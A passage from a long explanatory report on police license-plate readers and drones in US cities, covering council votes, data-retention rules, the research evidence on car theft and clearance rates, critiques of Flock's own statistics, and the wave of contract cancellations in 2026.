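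Like Maftah, the board noted that federal regulators had put foreign-made drones on a restricted list in December 2025, and Berkeley's plan relied on Chinese models. The board was more careful about the consequences, pointing out that the rule affects new equipment and doesn't ground drones a city already owns.

It also objected to buying the response drones from Flock, which already supplied Berkeley's plate readers. It said Flock had enabled a statewide search tool in July 2025 that led other agencies to search Berkeley's plate data for reasons such as "ICE". If one company ran everything, the city would find it harder to leave. In late October 2026, CalMatters still counted Berkeley among the cities where officials faced residents sceptical of drones.

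### Santa Ana's 4-3 vote

After the same kind of hearing, the city council in Santa Ana, Orange County, voted 4-3 on 3 February 2026 for a contract with Axon. The contract covers three Skydio drones that launch from docks on city buildings and two smaller ones for patrol officers and special weapons teams. Nobody had spoken in favour in Minneapolis, but Citizen Portal's *Santa Ana council approves police drone program in close 4–3 vote* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes nearly three hours of comment from people on both sides in Santa Ana.

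Police Chief Robert Rodriguez presented a limited programme in which police would use drones for crimes in progress, searches for missing people and large incidents, without facial recognition or continuous recording. Police would keep only video useful as evidence and publish audit logs. Members who voted yes expected to review the programme every year. They had less information than Berkeley's council because their own city's Police Oversight Commission had not reviewed the draft policy. Two members moved to send it to the commission first, but the motion failed 2-5.

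Santa Ana's Police Oversight Commission had asked about drones the previous October, and a deputy city manager answered that nobody had yet put a drone policy or budget to the council (Santa Ana Police Oversight Commission, 2025). Four months later the council approved the purchase without the commission's advice on the policy. AB 481 guarantees a public vote, but not that a city's oversight body can examine the plan first. By August police were flying at least one of the drones and had used it to catch truck thieves, according to DroneXL's *LAPD Chief Warns of Weaponized Spray Drones at the 2028 Olympics*.

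### The limits campaigners want

Campaigners in San Francisco and Berkeley concentrated on patrol, protests, where the camera points and how long police keep the video.

Opponents object to drone patrols because police can fly them without a specific reason. A pilot answering a 911 call knows where to go, what to look for and when to return. The Public Defender's letter argues that on patrol, police can watch people first and decide afterwards whether anyone deserves investigation. San Francisco police reply that a drone is an extension of an officer, and officers patrol without suspecting anyone in particular. Officers in cars do patrol that way, but they can't see over fences or film several blocks at once. Other cities' experience also weakens the police argument. Chula Vista, Corona, Culver City and Woodland all rule out drone patrols, and Chula Vista has still made nearly 20,000 flights.

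The San Francisco department said it was "not interested" in monitoring people exercising their First Amendment rights, and that its existing order on protests was "not directly associated" with drones. If police have no interest in filming protests, a ban would hardly affect them. According to the letter, a statement of intent does not bind the next chief. The letter also cites a federal case in which government agents secretly recorded church services and, the churches said, worshippers stopped coming. People may likewise stay away from a demonstration if they think police are recording who attends.

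Police have a stronger argument about safety, since someone could open fire in a crowd. In June 2025 Los Angeles's Police Commission extended drone use from a narrow set of dangerous situations to routine calls and large events, according to Los Angeles Times' *LAPD allowed to use drones as ‘first responders’ under new program* (2025). The following year police flew drones at least 31 times over an anti-ICE demonstration in January and 32 times over a "No Kings" rally in March, according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*. The figures come from software engineer John Wiseman's analysis of public flight data. They don't show what the cameras recorded, but so many flights look more like continuous coverage than a response to an emergency. Berkeley's board offered a compromise for large gatherings that would require a written threat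 assessment for the specific event, a supervisor's approval and limits on time and place.

Raising the camera on the way to a call would avoid filming most of the people a drone passes. Minneapolis had planned to point it at the horizon. San Francisco's Public Defender complained in a letter that the draft order never said when pilots must turn the camera away or switch it off. The department saw no need to restate privacy law in the order, because officers who fly drones must already obey it. But that law mostly concerns homes and yards, and the hundreds of people in the leaked flight apparently just happened to be in view. A rule about the camera would protect them too, and police would lose only what they might have noticed by chance on the way.

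The two cities differ most on how long police can keep video. San Francisco must delete video with no value as evidence after 30 days, unless a captain decides that an open investigation needs it. The letter calls for a written explanation of each exception, linking the video to the case. Police answered that city law already sets the retention period and that their storage system logs everyone who opens a file. The Department of Police Accountability had reason to doubt such assurances, because its audit of an older two-year limit on recordings of political events had found files going back to the anti-war demonstrations of 2003. Police replied that the handling of paper records in filing cabinets did not show how modern software would work.

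Berkeley's board wanted police to keep drone video for seven days instead of 60. It reasoned that police mostly wanted the drones for live viewing, and that a federal agent with a warrant can't obtain video that has been deleted. Because police worried about losing evidence, the board included an exception for video that matters to a case. But under the shorter period, a resident who complains about an officer two weeks after a flight may find that the video is gone. Neither period would have prevented San Francisco's leak, which exposed the feeds while the drones were still in the air.

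## Evidence on crime, investigations and response times

Police in nearly every city that debated plate readers or drones defended them by saying that they solve crimes, deter crimes and save lives. Each claim needs its own evidence. A plate reader solves a crime only if police would have failed without it. It deters crime if fewer people steal cars than otherwise would have, even if police make no extra arrests. Showing that it saves lives would require identifying people who would have died without it.

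Researchers estimate the effects of plate readers by comparing places that have them with similar places that don't. Police bought plate readers long before much of this research existed. About two-thirds of large American police agencies already had them when Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, called the evidence that they reduce crime or help solve it "scant".

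### Whether plate readers deter car theft

Researchers have mostly studied car theft, because a thief has to drive the stolen car past the cameras. The two randomised experiments are more than a decade old and tested readers mounted on patrol cars. Researchers led by Cynthia Lum of George Mason University assigned these patrol cars to car-theft hot spots and found no detectable effect on theft, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute.

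In Mesa, Arizona, a police squad used readers on some randomly chosen routes and checked plates by hand on others. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2011) reported in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona* that officers with readers checked eight to ten times as many plates and got nearly three times as many hits on stolen vehicles. But two weeks later, car theft was no lower on the reader routes than on the others. Car theft did fall in the weeks after the patrols with manual checks, perhaps because residents noticed those officers more, according to *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a research review by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank.

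CrimeSolutions, the U.S. Justice Department's guide to what works, rates plate readers on patrol cars "Ineffective" as a deterrent. That rating covers a few cars on short patrols, so it doesn't show whether a fixed network that monitors the same roads all day deters crime.

By January 2018, Milwaukee had installed nine fixed license-plate readers, mostly in areas with a lot of crime. In *Optimizing the Use of Video Technology to Improve Criminal Justice Outcomes*, Lawrence, Peterson and colleagues (2024) found that car theft then fell by 25 percent around the readers and by about 31 percent in similar areas without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison of only the areas with readers would therefore have been misleading. A new police chief also took office in the first quarter of 2018 and changed policies across the city, which may explain some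 of the fall in both groups.

Car theft rose steeply across the country from 2020 to 2023 and has fallen since, so a city that installed readers near the peak would probably have seen a drop even without them. San Diego's 20 percent drop between 2023 and 2024 happened during this national decline.

Atlantic City, New Jersey, looks like an ideal place for fixed readers because it is on a barrier island and police could cover every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes after the cameras arrived, but no fall in violent crime. However, the study had no comparison city, and the Reason Foundation notes that police started a separate crime-fighting programme in the same month. The cameras also worked for only 61 percent of the hours in a two-year period. One of the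 researchers wrote in City Journal that officers documented just 72 stops after alerts in that time, fewer than one a week. So few stops seem unlikely to have deterred many thieves.

### The 2026 study of 216 agencies

The best evidence that fixed readers deter theft comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. Flock Safety told them the month each of 216 agencies switched on its first camera, and they compared those agencies with about 1,800 others of similar size. In the following year, car theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much. According to Flock's *Independent Study* (2026), the effect was largest where the most cars had been stolen, and the company answered questions about its products but did not pay for the research.

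Mourtgos and Adams say their study is, to their knowledge, the first evaluation of fixed networks. They overlook the studies in Charlotte, Milwaukee and Atlantic City, though each of those covered only one city.

The main doubt is about why the agencies bought cameras when they did. Mourtgos and Adams reason that a general fall in crime would have reduced other property crime as well, which is a good argument against a general fall. But a police campaign against car thieves would also cut car theft and leave shoplifting alone, and Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge that departments often buy cameras as part of such a campaign. Arrests for car theft in the 216 agencies had already started to rise before the cameras went live, which suggests that some of these campaigns were under way. Some thieves may also have moved to the next town, in which case the cameras protected some car owners at the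 expense of others.

If the 11 percent estimate is right, a town that loses 200 cars a year would lose 22 fewer. At the $2,500 a year that Norfolk agreed to pay for each camera, a network of 20 would cost $50,000 a year, or about $2,300 for each theft prevented, not counting officers' time. Such a network could be worth its price in a town with a lot of car theft but not in one with little.

Supporters also cite studies of ordinary surveillance cameras. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute argued in The Atlantic that studies from Medellín, Stockholm, Montevideo and China should raise confidence in plate readers. The Reason Foundation replies that those studies measure how people behave near a visible camera in a confined space, such as a subway platform. The reply is strong because most critics of plate readers object to the searchable record of where people drove, and a city could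 install ordinary cameras without creating one.

### Flock's local success stories

Flock's marketing has relied on before-and-after comparisons. Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) checked the best-known one, from San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County that installed the cameras in June 2020. Residential burglaries there dropped from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021. Flock claimed credit for this and for a 70 percent fall in all crime.

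The improvement disappears over a longer period. San Marino recorded 60 residential burglaries in 2019 and 63 in 2023, while serious crimes rose from 230 to 231. Police Chief John Incontro, who likes the cameras, admitted that the 70 percent claim was inaccurate and said, "I definitely need to talk to their marketing folks."

The longer comparison discredits Flock's claim but doesn't prove that the cameras did nothing, because Forbes had no comparison town either. If burglary had risen by a third in neighbouring towns, San Marino's flat total would suggest that the cameras had helped.

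In Dayton, Ohio, Flock advertised a 43 percent fall in crime in one neighbourhood between 2018 and 2020. The cameras arrived only in March 2020, so they could have contributed only to the 28 percent fall from 2019 to 2020. When Forbes pointed out that crime had risen in Fort Worth, Texas, after the cameras went up, Flock's spokesman blamed "black swan events", such as the pandemic. But the Dayton figures cover March to July 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home, so it could also explain the fall there.

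### Arrests that would not otherwise have happened

Police usually report the number of arrests or cases in which plate readers "assisted" or were "involved". San Diego's 420 arrests and Mountain View's 41 suspects are examples. These counts don't show how many of those people police would have caught anyway.

Suppose thieves steal 1,000 cars in a city. Police nationally cleared 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023, so at that rate they would solve 82 without plate readers. If readers raise this by 16 percent, the full increase Mourtgos and Adams found, police solve 95. Suppose also that detectives search plate data routinely and it appears in 70 of the 95 case files. The chief can truthfully tell the council that plate readers were involved in 70 arrests, but the gain is only 13. Police would have made the other 57 arrests anyway, through a witness, a fingerprint or a traffic stop.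 Even 13 may be too high, because arrests were already rising before the cameras arrived.

Arrest counts also leave out some benefits. Incontro said the cameras helped his officers drop false leads, which saves time and spares innocent people.

Plate readers do seem to have helped in some investigations. In December 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded eight at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators had no name or plate number, only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. Police searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found the car. A quick alternative is hard to imagine. But supporters naturally cite dramatic cases like this one, and a single case can't show how often plate data is decisive.

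Koper and Lum studied license-plate readers in Charlotte, North Carolina, where police had 95 readers at 44 fixed positions. They compared how likely police were to close a case, and how soon, before and after the network was installed. Police solved more car thefts and robberies afterwards, especially where there were many readers, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Koper and Lum accounted for differences between cases. Charlotte had bought most of the readers to protect the 2012 Democratic National Convention and put many of them downtown, so a network designed around crime might do better. *LPR Deployment in the Field*, from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University, where both researchers work, describes the evidence for "modest improvements" in solving these crimes as tentative.

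The difference between license-plate readers being involved in a case and being necessary to it is clearest for stolen cars. In a company survey, more than 40 percent of Flock agencies said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Yet Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable rise in the share of stolen cars that police recovered. Both findings can be true, because most recovered cars turn up abandoned or crashed, or their owners find them. A camera may record such a car without changing whether the owner gets it back. In a post about the study, Flock described the survey as consistent with it but did not mention the finding on recoveries.

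Owners may get their cars back sooner. Mourtgos and Adams found that the typical recovered car was found about six hours earlier. Police in Eugene, Oregon, reported a much larger gain. Recoveries took an average of 15.3 hours with readers, down from nearly 50 the year before (Right Now Oregon, 2025). The police called this 30 percent faster, but the two averages imply nearly 70 percent. A few cars that take weeks to find can also distort an average, so there is good reason to prefer the smaller estimate.

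A plate reader can lead to an arrest for car theft only if the stolen car passes a working camera after the theft is reported and an officer is free to respond. *Flock Cameras Keep Proving They Work*, published by Garry's List, a site that campaigns for the cameras, reports that Flock's system in Oakland, California, produced more than 210,000 alerts for stolen cars and plates in six months, or over 1,100 a day. No police force could chase that many, even if every alert were correct. In Milwaukee, camera operators complained that alerts covered the other work on their screens. *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many studies and concluded that the technology's effect depends heavily on how a department uses it.

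### Flock's claim to solve a tenth of reported crime

Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* claims that police use Flock's products to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. The company surveyed its customers in 2023 and combined their answers with FBI data. Two Flock employees and two academics signed the paper, which covered 246 customers.

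The claim's size is a reason to doubt it. FBI figures for 2022 imply that police solved roughly 1.2 million violent and property crimes, so Flock would have had a part in more than half of them while serving about 4,000 communities. The claimed figure also counts involvement, so it would have the same weakness as the 70 arrests even if every department had kept perfect records.

Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, one of the two academics involved in a Flock study that says its license-plate readers solve crime, told 404 Media that police departments' information was "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis (*Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). He also said that he and his colleague had joined late in the process, according to Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime* (2024), a critical article despite its title. Columbia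 law professor Jeffrey Fagan told Forbes he doubted the paper would survive peer review.

Flock also reported that one additional camera per police officer is associated with a 9.1 percent increase in the clearance rate. Atlanta, where Flock is based, increased the number of cameras connected to its police network eightfold, to more than 28,000, but its clearance rates did not meaningfully improve, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). The network includes many kinds of cameras besides Flock's, so Atlanta's record doesn't isolate the effect of plate readers, although Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* describes the eightfold increase as one in Flock cameras. It is also a before-and-after comparison, and clearance rates might have fallen without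 the cameras.

### Saving lives

Flock Safety bases its claim to save lives mainly on cases of missing people. From a survey of its customers, it estimates that its technology helps police find about 10,000 of them a year. It calculated the total in two ways, getting 9,900 and 11,900. When it repeated each calculation 1,000 times, using a different random mix of the surveyed agencies each time, the results ranged from 8,000 to 19,600.

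This procedure shows how much the estimate depends on which of the surveyed agencies Flock included. It can't correct for agencies that remember their successes better than their failures, or for differences between the agencies that answered and those that didn't. It also doesn't show how many of the 10,000 people were in danger, or how many would have come home anyway. Some surely were in danger, and a camera that finds a confused elderly driver on a freezing night may well save a life, but the survey can't measure how often that happens.

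The 2026 study did not examine violent crime, so the closest thing to a measured effect on lives is the fall in shootings in Atlantic City, and the cause of that fall is uncertain.

### Cities that tried the cameras or switched them off

A local pilot rarely gives a council better evidence than a vendor's national figures. Lakewood, a city in Los Angeles County, tried 59 plate readers and 10 video cameras from Flock and reviewed the results on 24 March 2026. City of Lakewood's *Council Recap* (2026) says the system had helped with arrests, recovered stolen vehicles and generated leads. These claims show only that the system was involved, so a council member could accept them all and still not know what the city would lose by voting no. More than 40 people spoke at the review. Staff proposed a one-year agreement without automatic renewal or the acoustic detectors in the original package, and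 the council rejected it 3-2.

Better record-keeping would not fully solve the problem, because most cities are too small to distinguish the cameras' effect from chance. Eugene recorded 358 stolen cars in 11 months, and chance alone could easily move such a total by 50 from one year to the next. The 11 percent effect that Mourtgos and Adams estimate would be 39 cars, so Eugene's cameras could have that effect without the city being able to detect it.

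Car theft reportedly moved in opposite directions in two cities that shut off their cameras. Denver's contract with Flock ended in March 2026, before its replacement cameras from Axon were ready. Car theft that April was 29 percent lower than a year earlier, when the cameras were on, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026), which relays a local television report. In Richmond, California, car thefts rose 33 percent after the city shut its cameras off, according to Garry's List. Neither figure comes with a comparison city, and Denver's covers a single month, so they don't establish whether removing the cameras affected theft.

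Supporters also cite individual crimes. Stoll's *What Happened When Flock Cameras Went Dark* reports that in El Cerrito, next to Richmond, a man was killed two days after the city took down the last of its 40 cameras. Two days is too short to show that the cameras had been deterring anyone. The case is more relevant to whether police lost a lead they would otherwise have had.

### Drones that arrive first

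The performance figures that councils heard in Minneapolis, St. Paul and New Orleans came from police or Skydio. Most are about speed; for example, St. Paul police say their drones arrive four to seven minutes before officers.

The gap between a drone's arrival and an officer's can be a misleading measure of speed. An officer who would normally reach a call in eight minutes might slow down and arrive after 12 because a drone got there in three and showed that nobody was in danger. The log would record that the drone arrived nine minutes before the officer, although the caller waited four minutes longer for a person. This might be a good use of police time, but the log would look the same if the officer had been delayed. A department has to compare officers' arrival times on similar calls with and without a drone.

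A drone's early arrival improves the outcome only if someone can act on the video, as an operator did in St. Paul by guiding an officer to the child in the pond. Many of Chula Vista's flights are for low-risk calls, such as complaints about loud music, where arriving five minutes sooner probably makes no difference.

The number of calls that police close without sending an officer is a more useful measure, since closing calls this way frees officers for other work. St. Paul counted 11 percent of its drone calls as closed this way, but police might not have sent an officer to some of them even without a drone. A department would also need to check for mistakes, for example by counting repeat 911 calls from the same address within a few hours, because drone video of an empty yard doesn't show whether someone is hurt inside the house.

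St. Paul had 75 arrests involving drones, one for every 20 flights. This total also counts only drone involvement and does not show how the arrests went.

In Minneapolis, Jamison Whiting hoped drones would keep officers out of tense situations. These figures don't show whether drones do that, because none of them measures how often officers used force. A department could find out by comparing how often officers use force on calls with a drone and on similar calls without one. Officers seldom use force, so the comparison would need a great many calls, probably from several cities.

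### A study that could settle it

The most direct test of plate readers would be to choose at random which stolen-car cases get a search of stored plate data in, say, the first week. The difference in arrests between the two groups would be the number of arrests that the searches led to. Police could exempt urgent cases, such as kidnappings and shootings. Researchers would need about 15,000 cases to reliably detect a rise in the clearance rate from 8.2 to 9.5 percent. Eugene would take nearly 40 years to record that many car thefts, so many cities would have to take part.

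Measuring deterrence requires a different study design, because thieves don't know which cases detectives will search. Cities that have already decided to buy cameras could install them in a random order, and researchers could compare places that already have cameras with those still waiting. They should also count thefts in neighbouring towns, in case the cameras push theft there.

The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a project on roughly this scale, with 93 agencies in 27 states, that ended in June 2024. The project page lists no publications. The plan allowed a simple before-and-after comparison at sites where nothing better was possible, and those sites would have had the same problem as Milwaukee.

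Florida may offer a cheaper way to study whether the readers reduce car theft. The state ordered police to remove about 700 readers from its highways whether or not local chiefs thought they worked, so the removals depended less on local crime than a city's own decision would. Researchers could compare car theft in places that lost those readers with theft in similar places that never had any. Sheriffs who shut down all their readers would complicate the comparison, because they chose to go beyond the state's order.

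A department with a few drones can't send one to every call, so it could easily assign them by lottery. A computer would choose among eligible calls, and dispatchers would record what happened on all of them, including those where no drone flew. Police would reasonably refuse to assign drones to shootings at random, so for such emergencies researchers could compare calls just inside a drone's range with calls just outside it.

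A trial of plate readers could also test how long police need to keep the data by randomly assigning some departments to keep records for seven days and others for 30. The 2026 study can't separate the value of instant alerts from the value of searching old records. If alerts produce most of the benefit, a city could almost immediately delete records that don't trigger one and lose little. If police solve cases by searching stored records, as they apparently did after the Brown shooting, deleting them that quickly would make some crimes harder to solve.

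## The rules and contract decisions cities have used

Few councils have waited for trials like these before acting. *Ohio cities take different approaches to Flock camera privacy concerns* (Richmond and Halloran, 2026) reports that some communities are ending their Flock contracts while others are keeping the cameras under new rules. Cities elsewhere have split the same way. Each choice prevents some harms but leaves others possible, and some choices are much easier to reverse than others.

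### How many places have cancelled

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and the end of August 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Ninety of them did so in August, about four times as many as in July. In February, Michigan Public (2026) had reported a total of at least 30 since the start of 2025.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as terminations and non-renewals. It dates each one by the vote, announcement or press report, so a city can be listed while its cameras are still recording.

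The Institute for Justice (2026) has a newer total of 284 local governments by 22 October. Its database starts in 2025 and leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. The total is higher despite the stricter rule and later start, so cancellations must have continued quickly through September and October. The true figure is slightly lower, because the database lists Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice each. The list also includes some places with months left on their contracts, such as Richmond, Virginia, whose contract expires in July 2027.

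Even 284 is less than 5 percent of the 6,000 municipalities that Flock says it serves. Responding to the August figures, Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one. If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 losses that Secure Justice had counted for the year so far, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months. The company did not say how many it had added. Its ratio may leave out most of the losses, because a city that ends its contract early has not strictly declined to renew it. Of the 30 decisions in the Institute for Justice's list for October, 21 were early terminations.

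Flock had also lost its partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company. In October 2025, the two companies announced a plan to let police request footage from Ring owners through Flock's software. In February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for a different feature, which scans participating homes' footage for a lost dog. Many viewers found it creepy, and the companies soon called off their plan. Both told Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, that the work would have taken more time and money than they expected. Ring added that the connection was never live and that no video had changed hands. Their explanation may be true, but given the timing, the reaction to the advertisement likely played some part.

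Flock announced layoffs on 2 December, following earlier cuts in October (Primack, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, 2026). The same day, it announced new technology against misuse of its cameras (DiRienzo, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*, 2026). Flock blamed the layoffs on slower growth, which is still growth, so they don't contradict Terlecki.

### What a cancellation leaves in place

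The same day, Mayor Andrew Ginther of Columbus, Ohio, said his city would not renew its Flock contract. He had suspended the cameras in September, when police covered them with bags, and the contract was due to expire on 25 December, according to *Columbus will not renew Flock camera contract after reported misuse* (Shillcock, 2026). Letting a contract lapse is the simplest way to end one, since the city has nothing to terminate, but it is also easy to reverse. Ginther credited the technology with helping police, according to J News Network's *Columbus will not renew its Flock license plate reader contract* (2026), and his statement was about Flock, so the city could still buy plate readers from another company.

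Denver's council voted to end the city's relationship with Flock, but the mayor negotiated an extension that kept the contract running until March 2026. He did not need the council's approval because the extension was free. Councils control police technology mostly by voting on spending, so they may get no vote on a free contract. Flock later did much the same in Texas, where it suspended payments for 90 days so that cities could keep cameras the state had stopped funding.

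The mayor's decision kept police from suddenly losing the cameras, but Denver still had a gap in coverage because Axon's replacements were not ready. Three months before the Flock contract stopped, EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) listed Denver among 23 jurisdictions that had ended, cancelled or rejected Flock. The Institute for Justice's rules would exclude Denver because it switched vendors.

EFF calls free trials that skip the normal purchasing process a "pilot loophole", and Denver's extension similarly skipped that process at the end of a contract. El Paso's council closed both routes in September 2026, when it voted to shut down the city's 150 cameras and barred officials from deploying any in future without its approval. The rule applies regardless of price, so it should cover free offers too, though a later council could repeal it.

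Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, reported that several police departments had ended their Flock contracts and signed with a competing plate-reader company. In July 2026 Cleveland extended its Flock contract for six months while it looked for a new provider. Richmond (2026), in *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails*, reported that six council members opposed the extension and that there was evidence immigration authorities had accessed the cameras without the city's knowledge.

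Switching vendors may help a city that objects to Flock's terms or its national network. Flock's default terms give it a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence to disclose an agency's data for "investigative purposes", and Boston police joined the ACLU of Massachusetts in demanding changes, Gioino reported. The ACLU says many other companies sell systems designed for local use, in which cameras check plates only against a list that local police wrote. This would keep out other agencies' mistakes and priorities, but the cameras would also miss a car stolen in the next town.

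Switching vendors does very little about wrongful stops or the storage of everyone's movements. A competitor's cameras would also record every passing car, and unless the city dropped the national hot lists, they would check plates against the same entries, including the errors. A few councils have therefore refused the alternatives as well. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled Flock and rejected a proposal to replace its cameras with Axon's. Albany, California, voted against Motorola readers three days before its Flock contract expired, and Princeton, Texas, gave up both companies' cameras at once. Drones can also bring plate reading back to a city that has cancelled it, since some drones read plates in flight and ending a contract for pole-mounted cameras does not affect them.

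A city that cancels its contract may still have cameras run by other governments in or near it. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract in August 2026, but other local governments still have cameras inside the city limits. The city of Newburgh, New York, cancelled its contract, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh kept its cameras. Cameras will still record residents who commute across such a boundary, under rules their own council did not write.

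Cancellations can weaken neighbouring agencies' systems. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, argues that every departure leaves the remaining agencies with fewer places to search. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city was leaving because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Nearby Henrico County had voted to leave the same month. Flock's national losses are small, but several cancellations in one region can make the network much less useful there.

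### Deleting the data within minutes

Many people seem willing to keep cameras if the rules are better. In a survey reported in Police1's *Survey* (2026), 54 percent of respondents opposed plate readers but nearly 60 percent favoured keeping existing programmes, so at least one in eight must have given both answers. Many also said that more safeguards would raise their support.

New Hampshire has the strictest safeguard short of a ban. Police there must delete plate data within three minutes unless it matches an active investigation, according to breached.company, a cybersecurity blog. That is enough time to check a plate against the hot list, which takes seconds, and send an alert if it matches. If there is no match, the record is deleted too soon for detectives to search it later.

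Norfolk's cameras recorded about 41 million passing vehicles in four weeks, and they recorded Lee Schmidt, one of the drivers suing the city, 3.2 times a day on average. At those rates, police would hold roughly the following at any moment under different rules.

| Retention period | Where it comes from | Vehicle records held | Sightings of Schmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Flock's default until August 2026 | 44 million | 96 |
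| 21 days | Virginia law | 31 million | 67 |
| 10 days | A bill in the U.S. Senate | 15 million | 32 |
| 7 days | Flock's new default | 10 million | 22 |
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire law | 3,000 | Almost always none |

Flock's change from keeping records for 30 days to keeping them for seven removes more than three-quarters of them, but 22 sightings in a week could still reveal a driver's routine. The three-minute rule leaves no history to search, so it would have prevented the network searches that led Mountain View and Pflugerville to cancel their contracts.

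It would not prevent the harms that begin with an alert, such as the stop in Plymouth. Cameras would also still check plates against the FBI's immigration list, because that check happens as the car passes. The list serves ICE, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). A dishonest officer might be able to follow a former partner by putting her plate on a hot list, since every match would be exempt from deletion. To prevent this, a city has to control who can add plates to hot lists, and why.

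The blog argues that New Hampshire's rule preserves the legitimate use of plate readers. The rule does so for stolen cars and outstanding warrants, but not for investigations in which police learn only later what they are looking for, as they did after the shooting at Brown University.

According to the blog, Vermont has gone further and in effect blocked general use of the cameras. Both states acted by law, so only their legislatures can reverse the decision. But a police chief can usually change a retention setting the city chose itself, and Flock has shown that it can change its default for new customers at any time.

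### State limits on purpose and sharing

The National Conference of State Legislatures counts at least 28 states with laws that expressly address plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026). In other states, a city's own policy may be the only rule specific to plate readers.

A city's rules do not necessarily bind the outside agencies that can search its data. When Hutto, Texas, dropped Flock in September 2026, its council was concerned that partner agencies could see the city's data without having to follow its police department's rules. That month, a sheriff and several police departments around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, ended their contracts after learning that their data had gone to agencies in other states, whose officers could search it under their own rules.

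A state law can bind every department in the state, and sometimes the vendor as well. Flock told Gioino that it automatically blocks immigration-related searches across California to comply with the law there, so individual cities do not have to find the right setting. Schwartz and Alajaji (2026) argue more broadly for state action in *EFF’s State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*. They argue that AI and national data sharing have turned local cameras into a single tracking network, which would be difficult for any one council to control.

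But a law against a search doesn't always prevent it. Illinois restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement, yet an audit found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection had searched for drivers there. The state's law wasn't enough for Evanston, a Chicago suburb, which made Flock remove 19 cameras in August 2025, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. The article also says Flock was "found guilty" of breaking the law in at least one state, which overstates an audit.

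Rules that limit why officers may use these systems also depend on officers giving their purpose honestly. Virginia requires case numbers, but Norfolk police do not check them. Even an unchecked number helps an investigator who already suspects an officer, because a false number is easier to disprove than a vague word such as "investigation".

### Criminal penalties for misuse

Prosecutors have charged officers under laws not written for plate readers, such as misuse of official information in Lufkin, Texas, and misconduct in office in Milwaukee. On 23 September 2026, police arrested five Indianapolis officers for allegedly making dozens and sometimes hundreds of searches for people they knew, Smalley reported. The Record also reported recent abuse by eight officers in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta.

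The main reason to doubt that penalties are enough is how many searches an officer can make before being caught. The officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times before his arrest. An officer who thinks nobody reads the log has little reason to fear a penalty, however severe, so penalties should work much better in departments that check their officers' searches.

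They also apply only to conduct that the law forbids. San Diego's internal affairs investigators searched for a domestic violence victim's car under their department's interpretation of its policy, and the officers in Plymouth acted on an alert they believed. Flock's new terms of use prohibit customers from using its services to harass or stalk anyone, but the customer is the police department, so Flock can cut off a whole department and only a prosecutor can charge the officer.

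### Transparency portals

Mountain View's police kept a transparency portal, a public web page about their cameras. Such a portal doesn't block any searches, but it gives residents and reporters information they can question. It is less useful if it is incomplete, as Mountain View's was.

A department can also take its portal down. Tempe, Arizona, opened one in August 2026 and stopped automatically sharing its data with other police that month. Fortune (2026) reported that the city then cancelled the whole programme and removed the portal. Removing the portal was reasonable because Tempe had no cameras left to report on, but the fact that the reforms ended so soon suggests they came too late to restore trust.

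The Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (Seets, 2026) is the broadest attempt to see what departments disclose. It examines where Flock's cameras are and how 1,517 agencies report using them, but it leaves out most of Flock's customers. Seets had to take the cameras' locations from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. She also cites Flock's estimate that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. Like the arrest totals that police chiefs give their councils, that estimate counts only the cameras' involvement.

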